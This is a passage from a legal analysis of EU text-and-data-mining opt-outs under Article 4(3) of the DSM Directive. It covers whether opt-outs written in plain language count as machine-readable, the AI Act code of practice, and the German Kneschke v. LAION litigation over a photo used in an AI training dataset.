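Article 4(3) requires an opt-out to be expressed in an "appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means", and "such as" normally introduces an example. So even if Peukert is right about the meaning of "machine-readable", an opt-out in ordinary language may still be appropriate. He doesn't address this in his Kraków slides, where he answers the question of when an opt-out is expressed in an appropriate manner by saying what is machine-readable.

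Recital 18's stricter rule for public online content could supply the missing step. But the recital also lists a website's terms and conditions among machine-readable means, so Peukert cannot easily rely on the stricter rule and ignore that part. He could reply that the recital refers only to terms in a structured format, such as TDMRep policy files or RSL licences. That reading is possible but strained, because website terms in 2019 were normally written in prose. In Germany, section 44b makes machine-readability compulsory for works available online, which removes the "such as" argument but leaves the meaning of "machine-readable" open.

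The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) asks whether anything on a website is not machine-readable, since the mining exception concerns machines that read. The question is harder to dismiss now that AI companies sell models that can interpret contracts. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act also requires providers to identify opt-outs "including through state-of-the-art technologies", which are not needed to read a robots.txt file. This is awkward for Peukert, who interprets the Directive consistently with the AI Act. He could answer that Article 53 covers only opt-outs that are already valid under Article 4(3), and that the advanced technology might be needed for metadata or for recognising copies. That answer is sound, but it means the AI Act doesn't help settle what counts as machine-readable.

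Scale is a better argument for his reading. A crawler that visits billions of pages has to decide automatically what it may copy. Terms can appear at any web address and in any language, and phrases such as "all rights reserved" leave it unclear whether the owner is refusing mining. In a written submission to the Hamburg appeal court, LAION argued that software must be able to find, understand and correctly classify a restriction without risk of misinterpretation. A Wolters Kluwer author also thinks that opt-outs can work at scale only with a shared vocabulary. Uncertainty burdens researchers as well as companies. Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), a German association of computer scientists, complains that poorly standardised opt-outs force researchers to filter massive datasets, which often makes the data less representative.

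Still, developers could process some opt-outs written in prose, even at scale. Terms usually apply to a whole site, so a developer could have a model read them once and check for changes at intervals. The standard cannot require a method to be free of all error, because robots.txt also leaves gaps, such as a new crawler that the publisher has not yet named. A court could accept terms that appear in the usual place and expressly refuse mining or AI training, while rejecting vague copyright notices. That would keep much of the certainty Peukert wants and give recital 18 its natural meaning.

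Robots.txt also doesn't travel with copies of a work. The law firm Garrigues points out that the file is irrelevant when a small creator's work circulates by email or messaging, and warns that Article 4(3) could work mainly for large players. But terms of service wouldn't help small creators either, since an illustrator who posts on a social network can't change its terms or its robots.txt file. The objection supports metadata and registries, which can identify the work itself, more than it supports opt-outs written in prose.

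### What the Code can prove

The Kraków slide leaves out the second paragraph of Measure 1.3, which preserves rightsholders' right to opt out "in any appropriate manner", whether by machine-readable means for content available online "or by other means". According to the chapter's recitals, interpreting copyright law is up to the courts, and following the Code does not amount to complying with that law. Signatories must also check their policies against each member state's version of Article 4(3) before they copy anything there, or risk liability. Under the Code, an opt-out can therefore be valid even if the Code's list of protocols does not cover it.

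Oxford Law Blogs reaches the opposite conclusion to Peukert's, that the Code confirms opt-outs may take either form. This also goes too far, because the Code's clause leaves the right to opt out unchanged and so doesn't define it.

A voluntary code under the AI Act cannot bind a court interpreting the Directive, but it can be evidence of what was technically workable in 2025, which bears on what is "appropriate". However, COMMUNIA's account suggests that the code emphasized standards because of what its drafters thought they could demand of providers. Which opt-outs are valid is a separate question, as Peukert's contrast between copyright law and the AI Act implies.

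Another reason for caution is that Peukert relies on a document whose drafting he led. A court would want independent reasons for his conclusion. The European Commission has not adopted that conclusion. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) left the meaning and scope of opt-outs to the Court of Justice.

### Criticism of Measure 1.3 and the missing list

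COMMUNIA welcomed the stronger commitment to other protocols but complained that the final Code had abandoned all public disclosure commitments. The complaint is only partly right. The Code doesn't require signatories to publish their copyright policies and only encourages them to publish a summary, but Measure 1.3 commits them to publishing information about their crawlers and how they comply with opt-outs.

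A larger gap concerns datasets that other people have collected. The experts proposed a duty of due diligence for these datasets but dropped it after every stakeholder group criticized it. Measure 1.3 now applies only when a signatory crawls the web itself or has someone do so on its behalf. Copyright law still applies when a signatory downloads a dataset, but the measure doesn't require it to check whether the compiler respected opt-outs.

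AEPO-ARTIS, an organisation for performers, also criticises the Commission for helping AI developers standardise labels for synthetic content when it gave rightsholders no similar help before the mining exception took effect. Creative Commons, which provides open licences, complains in *Key Issues* (2026) of "no respect for existing tools", including robots.txt.

The commitment to follow further protocols has little practical effect until standards bodies or stakeholders agree on them. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, the Commission opened a consultation in 2025 to produce a list of protocols and promised to review the list at least every two years. The consultation closed on 23 January 2026. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* (2026) reports "strong disagreement" over the seven protocols under evaluation.

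A workshop on 2 June did not resolve the issue, and the Commission postponed the next one. The Disruptive Competition Project complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops. It considers none of the seven protocols fit for purpose. The German digital association Bitkom (2026), however, told the Commission that its members had experience with TDMRep, C2PA (a standard for recording a file's origin) and ai.txt. In October, Creative Commons reported that there was still no agreed standard. For now, robots.txt is the only protocol that the Code names and requires signatories to follow.

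The Commission has also studied a registry based on digital fingerprints, which are codes computed from the content itself. According to Out-Law News, these can identify a work even after someone has shared, reformatted or renamed it. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* says the registry would complement existing methods and leave the choice to rightsholders. The photo agency could register its catalogue once, and a developer could then recognise its picture on the newspaper's site or in a dataset collected years earlier. That would make an opt-out for the work itself practical, although lawmakers or courts would still have to decide whether a late entry obliges the developer to delete copies it already holds.

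## The LAION case and other rulings on opt-outs

German courts have considered the legal effect of a plain-language opt-out in a dispute over a stock photograph. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that publishes free datasets for AI research, for downloading one of his pictures although his photo agency's terms banned bots. LAION won in the Hamburg Regional Court in 2024 and in the Higher Regional Court in 2025, but the two courts disagreed about the agency's terms. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has yet to rule.

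### The picture and the dataset

In the second half of 2021, LAION built a table of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a short description. The table contains no pictures. LAION took the links and descriptions from an older American dataset. To check whether the descriptions were accurate, it downloaded the pictures and used software to compare each one with its description. According to the 2024 judgment of the Hamburg Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG) in *Kneschke/LAION*, the software was apparently CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture matches a text. LAION dropped the pairs that matched poorly and listed the rest.

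LAION copied a watermarked preview of Kneschke's picture, which anyone could open on the agency's website. Since at least January 2021, the agency had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site or its content. The ban was written in ordinary English on a usage page and gave scraping and downloading as examples. Kneschke asked for an injunction against the copying. The parties disputed whether LAION had deleted the file after the check.

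### The Regional Court's remarks on plain language

On 27 September 2024 the Regional Court dismissed the suit. It first rejected LAION's argument that the download was only a temporary copy, for which copyright law has a separate exception. LAION had deliberately downloaded the file to analyse it and had itself programmed any deletion. LAION therefore needed one of the mining exceptions.

The court readily classified the check as mining because it produced information about a correlation, namely whether the picture and description matched. It doubted Schack and Dornis's narrower reading because it saw no clear line between information hidden in a digital work and the work's creative content. It also relied on Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, which in its view showed beyond doubt that the EU legislature considers Article 4 of the DSM Directive to cover the creation of training datasets. Peukert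 draws the same inference from the AI Act but extends it to training. The court left open whether AI training as a whole is mining.

Kneschke's opt-out was a greater obstacle for LAION. The court thought that the agency could reserve rights in the pictures it licensed and that Kneschke could rely on that reservation. It also considered the clause explicit enough, even though the clause covered the whole site. The German legislature had wanted crawlers to be able to check for opt-outs automatically, so the court interpreted "machine-readable" as "machine-understandable". It was inclined to accept opt-outs written only in natural language as machine-readable, depending on the technology available at the time of copying.

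One of the court's reasons was the AI Act's reference to "state-of-the-art technologies", which it took to include AI that understands prose. It also saw a contradiction in letting companies build ever better text-reading models under the mining exception without expecting them to use existing models to find opt-outs. Supporters of LAION's position could cite EU rules on public-sector information, under which data is "machine-readable" only if software can easily recognise it. The court doubted that this definition applied to Article 4(3), because those rules impose duties only on public bodies, whereas Article 4(3) has to balance miners' interests against those of rightsholders.

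The court read copyright law together with the AI Act, as Peukert recommends, but leaned towards the opposite answer from his on opt-outs written in plain language. Its remarks did not affect the result, because LAION won under the research exception, to which opt-outs do not apply.

Bernt Hugenholtz, an emeritus professor at the University of Amsterdam, criticised the remarks in a note published with LG Hamburg's judgment. He accepted that an advanced language model could interpret the agency's terms but pointed out that large-scale web crawlers are very simple programs without such a model. Peukert later reached a similar conclusion, that only protocols readable by crawlers count. Hugenholtz's note is not entirely independent support for it, though, because he relied on a draft of Peukert's Code chapter as evidence of market practice.

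### The appeal judgment and the technology of 2021

The Higher Regional Court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. The court explained in its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), that LAION could rely on both the general mining exception and the research exception. The agency's opt-out counted as Kneschke's own because he had used the agency to market his pictures, but it was not in the required machine-readable form.

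The appeal judges agreed with the lower court on the definition of mining. According to the law firm CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, they added that a match between picture and text would at least be "other" information if it were not a correlation. It made no difference whether the later training of generative models would also count as mining.

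Peukert stays within these limits in his Tokyo slides, where he cites the judgment only for dataset-building. He classes dataset-building among "conventional forms of big data analysis" and lists generative training separately. He does not discuss the Regional Court's judgment or the appeal court's ruling on opt-outs in those slides. Szpunar, in his November 2026 opinion in *Like Company*, considers copying before and during training together, and the finished model separately. The line between building a dataset and training on it would matter less if the Court of Justice followed him.

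The appeal court agreed with the Regional Court that software has to understand an opt-out. The court held that this means software must be able to capture the text and interpret it, so that an automated process leaves the reserved content alone. The agency's clause met the first condition because it appeared in the terms and in the website's source code. But it banned bots in general without mentioning text and data mining, and the court was not satisfied that software in the second half of 2021 could work out that the ban included mining. Generative systems with that ability became publicly available only at the end of 2022. LAION was already using an AI model, but matching a photograph to a caption is much simpler than interpreting a contract.

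Who bears the burden of proof may matter more in later cases than this finding. CMS explains that whoever relies on the mining exception must prove that no valid opt-out existed. But the rightsholder must first set out that there was an opt-out, what form it took and, where necessary, why it was machine-readable. German lawyers call this a secondary burden of presentation. It normally requires a party only to state the relevant facts in detail, which the opponent must then disprove. Yet Kneschke lost because he had neither set out nor proved that the necessary software existed in 2021, which comes close to putting the burden of proof on him.

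A photographer suing over a download made today could easily meet this requirement by naming a current language model and showing how it interprets the clause. The developer would then have to prove that its crawler could not have acted on the text. Under Peukert's rule, neither side would need this evidence, because a court would only have to check whether the site had used a recognised protocol.

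The judges also applied the three-step test and found that the copying passed. It was an internal process that did not interfere with the normal sale of the picture, and LAION's interest in it outweighed the harm to Kneschke. They counted in LAION's favour that it was non-commercial and that an effective opt-out would have prevented the copying. A commercial developer could not rely on the first point. The second assumes that a photographer in 2021 could have opted out effectively, but Kneschke depended on his agency for that because it controlled the website. Kneschke was also not entitled to payment. heise's *AI Training* reports that the court attributed this to the legislature's decision not to require remuneration for uses under the exception.

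### Content scraped today

Under both Peukert's rule and the appeal court's test, the agency's clause has no effect on a download made in 2021, but the two would probably give different results for a download made today. Peukert's rule depends on the type of signal and excludes prose, however well software understands it. The appeal court's test depends on what software could do at the time, and current models can work out that a ban on bots covers mining. In *LAION Round 2*, Paul Keller, an editor of the IETF's vocabulary draft, doubts that a court would decide an otherwise identical dispute from 2025 in the same way. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court also accepted that the law prescribes no specific format, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that allows only technical protocols.

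The appeal court's test could still lead to Peukert's result, because software has to find an opt-out before it can interpret it. LAION worked from a list of links to image files, so its downloader had no reason to open the agency's page about usage. A downloader that worked the same way today would also miss the clause, even if its operator had an excellent language model. A robots.txt file is always at the same address on a site. A court could therefore require rightsholders to put their opt-outs where downloaders normally look, but it could equally require developers to check each site's terms before downloading its images.

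Peukert's rule also has the advantage of giving the same result whatever the date. Under the appeal court's test, the same sentence could be ineffective in 2021, debatable in early 2023 and effective today. A developer that had collected its corpus over several years would need to know when it made each copy and what software could do at the time. But the rule that gives developers this certainty disadvantages rightsholders who have stated a clear ban in prose. LG München I (2026) records in the Suno judgment that GEMA, for example, declared its opt-out in the imprint of its website, the page that identifies a site's operator. On Peukert's reading, that declaration would have no effect on content available online unless a technical signal accompanied it.

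Courts in two other countries had already considered the form of opt-outs, in cases that did not involve AI training. In *DPG Media v. HowardsHome*, decided in October 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that Article 4(3) does not require a single technical standard, but that automated systems must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court accepted that a privacy or data policy on a public web page could make an "appropriate" reservation by banning scraping or mining. Keller comments that the Danish court in effect treated anything publicly accessible online as machine-readable.

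The Dutch test is close to the Hamburg appeal court's. It is compatible with Peukert's preference for protocols, since neither insists on one standard, but it would also accept opt-outs written in prose once software can reliably find and process them. The Danish ruling directly contradicts Peukert's view, but it would be difficult to apply in Germany because an "appropriate" form is not enough under section 44b.

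If the agency's clause came before each court, the likely results would be:

| Test | Picture downloaded in 2021 | Picture downloaded today |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court (remarks only) | Probably valid | Probably valid |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court | Invalid | Probably valid, if software can find the clause |
| Amsterdam District Court | Doubtful | Probably valid, if software can find the clause |
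| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | Probably valid | Probably valid |
| Peukert | Invalid | Invalid |

### Datasets built for research

Both Hamburg courts held that the research exception covered LAION's download. Rightsholders cannot opt out of that exception, so even a valid opt-out in robots.txt would not have helped Kneschke.

The Regional Court defined research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge, including preparatory work, because researchers often have to collect data before they can draw conclusions from them. LAION's table had not produced new knowledge by itself, but LAION had published it free of charge for people who study neural networks, and that was enough for the court. It did not have to decide whether LAION also developed its own models. The appeal court agreed with the result and described the creation of the dataset as applied research, because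 the procedure was methodical, verifiable and aimed at later knowledge.

Kneschke had objected that commercial image generators also used the dataset, but neither court thought this mattered. A headnote in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) gives the Regional Court's rule that creating a dataset for free publication is non-commercial, whatever third parties do with it. Some of LAION's members had paid jobs at AI companies, but the Regional Court refused to attribute those companies' activities to the association. The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht added that no private company had a decisive influence over LAION.

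This gives companies considerable freedom. The Regional Court considered an institution's funding irrelevant to whether its research is non-commercial, so a company could apparently pay for a dataset it wants to use, as long as it did not control the institution and secure preferential access to the results. If the institution publishes everything openly, nobody has preferential access. Hogan Lovells considers commercial use an inherent consequence of LAION's open-source approach. A rule against such use would make it hard to share data with university researchers without checking who else downloads it.

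However, the exception does not pass from LAION to its users. Because the table contains only links, a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them itself. Each download is a new copy, for which a commercial developer ordinarily needs Article 4 and must respect any opt-out in force at that time. If the agency had blocked AI crawlers in its robots.txt file in 2023, LAION's copy from 2021 would still be lawful, but a company that followed the link in 2026 would have to respect the block. The company would benefit from LAION's checks of the descriptions but would not acquire any right to the photograph.

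The legal position would be different for a dataset that contained the pictures themselves. German law allows a non-commercial research organisation to share its copies with a defined group for joint research, or with individuals who check the quality of the work, but this does not cover publishing billions of photographs for everyone. CMS also thinks courts might decide differently if a dataset stored works permanently.

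The greater difficulty for rightsholders is finding out what a company has copied. Kneschke could find the link to his picture because LAION had published its table, but developers rarely publish their own collections. The AI Act's public summary of training data partly remedies this because it must list large public datasets, as Peukert noted in Tokyo. A photographer could learn from the summary that a company had used LAION's table, but not whether it had downloaded a particular picture. Peukert also listed a European Parliament proposal under which, if a provider had not been fully transparent, courts would presume it had used the work unless it proved otherwise. He did not say in the slides whether he supports the proposal.

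### The appeal to the Federal Court of Justice

Kneschke confirmed in December 2025 that he was appealing, according to Preiss's *Laion AI image scraping row escalates* (2025). CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the court's announcement of the hearing, which took place on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports that the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and stressed that the case was only about the dataset, regardless of whether anyone later used the data for training.

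At the hearing, Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION had not been mining, because mining means analysing large quantities of data and LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called this comparison a model example of data mining. Kneschke's argument would undermine the broad definition on which Peukert relies, but it has little support in the wording. Section 44b refers to the analysis of "individual or several" works, and the Directive's definition sets no minimum quantity.

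The Federal Court of Justice will announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). It may first refer questions to the EU Court of Justice, because the German provisions are based on the Directive. It could also uphold LAION's victory on the research exception alone, and would then not need to decide whether the agency's clause was machine-readable. If it does decide that point and agrees with the appeal court about the technology of 2021, it will remain unclear whether a similar clause is machine-readable today, unless the judges adopt a general rule like Peukert's.
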